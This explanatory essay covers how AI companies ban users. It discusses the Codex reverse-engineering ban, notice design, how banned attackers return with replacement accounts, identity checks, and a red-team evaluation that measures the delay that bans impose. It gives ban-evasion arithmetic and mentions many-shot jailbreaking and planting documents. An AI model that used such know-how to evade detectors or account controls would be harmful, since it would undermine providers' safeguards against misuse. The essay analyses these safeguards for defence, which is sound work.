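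On October 23, 2026, a security researcher who posts on X as log4j reported what may have been a mistaken ban. The researcher had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to study the software of a Samsung television, and wrote that OpenAI had closed the account for "cyber abuse", at a cost of about $500. The researcher said the work was confined to a device they owned and never involved finding or exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check what triggered the ban.

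VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) describes two other users with similar trouble. One said on October 12 that they had lost a four-year-old account, and the other, a developer, received a warning after a security review of their own code. OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied publicly on October 26. Koebler's *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (2026) reports that Gogineni called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and wrote that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex.

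On November 3, eleven days after the ban, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored access. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, notes that the email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy. The account of the reversal, like that of the ban, comes from the user. The screenshot and Gogineni's reply are consistent and make a mistake the most likely explanation, but they don't confirm that the television was the reason for the ban.

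Less than a week later, many ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning, some of them on the $200-a-month plan. OpenAI's support account replied that it couldn't handle individual cases in a public forum, according to *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. It told users to appeal through the link in their notification email, or through a form if they hadn't received one. It gave no reason for the bans.

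### How much to tell a suspended user

No AI Lockout argues that an ordinary appeal should get a real review, a real reason and a way to regain access, because most people can't draw public attention to their case as log4j did. The argument for giving a reason is partly practical. A suspended moderator who is told only that they broke the rules can't know whether to explain the 200 hateful posts they submitted on Monday or a file they uploaded on Thursday. If they can explain, the reviewer learns about a type of work that the detector misjudges and can correct the same mistake on other accounts.

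The argument for withholding details from the notices is that attackers read them too. An attacker who learns which passage triggered the detector, and how close the score was to the threshold, can change that passage and try again. Attackers already learn something from every refusal, but a detailed explanation would save them many attempts.

Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to different information. To defend themselves, users need to know the rule they broke, the dates, and the document or conversation involved. They don't need the score, the threshold or the name of the detector, which are mainly useful for evading detection. Naming the conversation reveals that the operator noticed it, but this helps an attacker much less if the operator sends one notice covering several requests after the account reaches its limit, rather than explaining each flag immediately. In the most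 dangerous fields, such as biological weapons, an operator could reasonably name only the rule and let an independent reviewer see the rest.

The reviewer should not be the person who imposed the ban, and should see who uploaded each document as well as who asked the question. Otherwise an employee whose search retrieved a planted page might have to prove they didn't upload it, when the operator could check that in its own logs. Eleven days is a long time to be without a work tool, so if the evidence doesn't suggest serious harm, the operator can restore short inputs while the appeal is pending and keep uploads blocked.

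A service can ban people and still let them retrieve their work. People whose consumer accounts Anthropic has banned under its Usage Policy can still log in to export their data and reach the appeal form. Some of the ChatGPT users who complained in November said they had lost access to years of chats and work material.

### Replacement accounts

A banned person can open another account. Suppose the detector catches each harmful attempt with probability p, and the operator closes an account after k flags. On average:

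attempts per account = k / p

accounts needed for N attempts = N × p / k

If an account is suspended after five flags and each attempt to submit harmful text has a 0.7 chance of being detected, an account lasts about seven attempts, so an attacker needs about 14 accounts to make 100 attempts. Lowering the limit to three flags raises the number of accounts needed to about 23, but it also suspends many more honest users.

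Recognizing a returning person makes a bigger difference. If the operator links each new account to the banned one and closes it at its first flag, the person needs about 66 accounts to make the 100 attempts, because the attempts produce 70 flags on average, with five on the first account and one on each later account.

This depends on reliable links between accounts, which are hard to get. OpenAI had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but the company found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account only after the police released the attacker's name. Links can also be wrong, because families share computers and colleagues share payment cards. In the November complaints, some people said they had used ChatGPT normally and lost their accounts because OpenAI's system had linked them to someone already banned. A link is therefore a good reason to review a new account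 after its first flag, but a poor reason to close an account with no flags.

How well a ban deters someone depends on how much money and time it takes to replace the account. At $20 each, 14 accounts cost $280. If accounts are free but each takes two hours to open, opening 13 more takes 26 hours. That would discourage someone who wants to see a chatbot insult people, but not the person Clymer and colleagues have in mind, who has up to $30,000 and is prepared to spend more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm.

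Clymer and colleagues propose measuring this delay instead of guessing it. Their hypothetical developer runs two tests:

1. In the main evaluation, testers try to get past the safeguards, and nobody closes their accounts. When a tester would have been banned, the developer informs them and adds a penalty to their recorded time.
2. In the ban evaluation, a separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks. The result sets the size of the penalty.

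Timing account replacement separately from the attack itself keeps testers from spending their days on registration forms, which would make the results more erratic. If a tester needs 40 hours and 13 replacement accounts to obtain a set of harmful answers, and each replacement takes two hours, the total is 66 hours. The developer then compares totals like this with estimates of how long would-be attackers would persist. Testers can't try illegal methods, such as using someone else's identity, so experts have to estimate how long those take, which makes the time added by suspensions least certain for the most determined attackers.

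### Identity checks and their limits

Identity verification is the surest way to make new accounts harder to obtain. Clymer and colleagues include it among their safeguards so that banned people have trouble returning and attract suspicion if they try. Anthropic began introducing it for a few uses in April 2026, including access to certain capabilities, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*.

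Around November 2, OpenAI took the milder step of limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 机器之心. The limit seems aimed mostly at people who resell access. It would also make 14 paid accounts harder to get, though it doesn't restrict free ones.

Identity checks require honest users to hand over documents that could leak, and some people have no suitable documents or have good reason not to show them. An operator can ask for identification only when someone wants what an attacker needs most, such as million-token inputs or bulk uploads. A new account could be limited to short inputs until it passes a check or has a few months of ordinary use. Fourteen new accounts would then be of little use for many-shot jailbreaking, and most people would never have to show a document.

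Account checks don't apply to models that people download and run themselves. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposals because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A company that hosts an open model can still suspend its own customers, but a suspended customer can run a copy elsewhere, without the audit, the filters or the logs. Mistaken bans give honest users a reason to do the same, and some of the people whom Codex and Claude blocked from reverse engineering have already moved in that direction. Matt Brown, a security researcher, told 404 Media that he was buying hardware to run models himself because the large companies' rules change without warning.

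An operator has more control over its own document store. If it withdraws a person's right to add documents, that person can't plant new demonstrations there, whatever model they use at home. The operator still has to search the store for everything they submitted before the ban.
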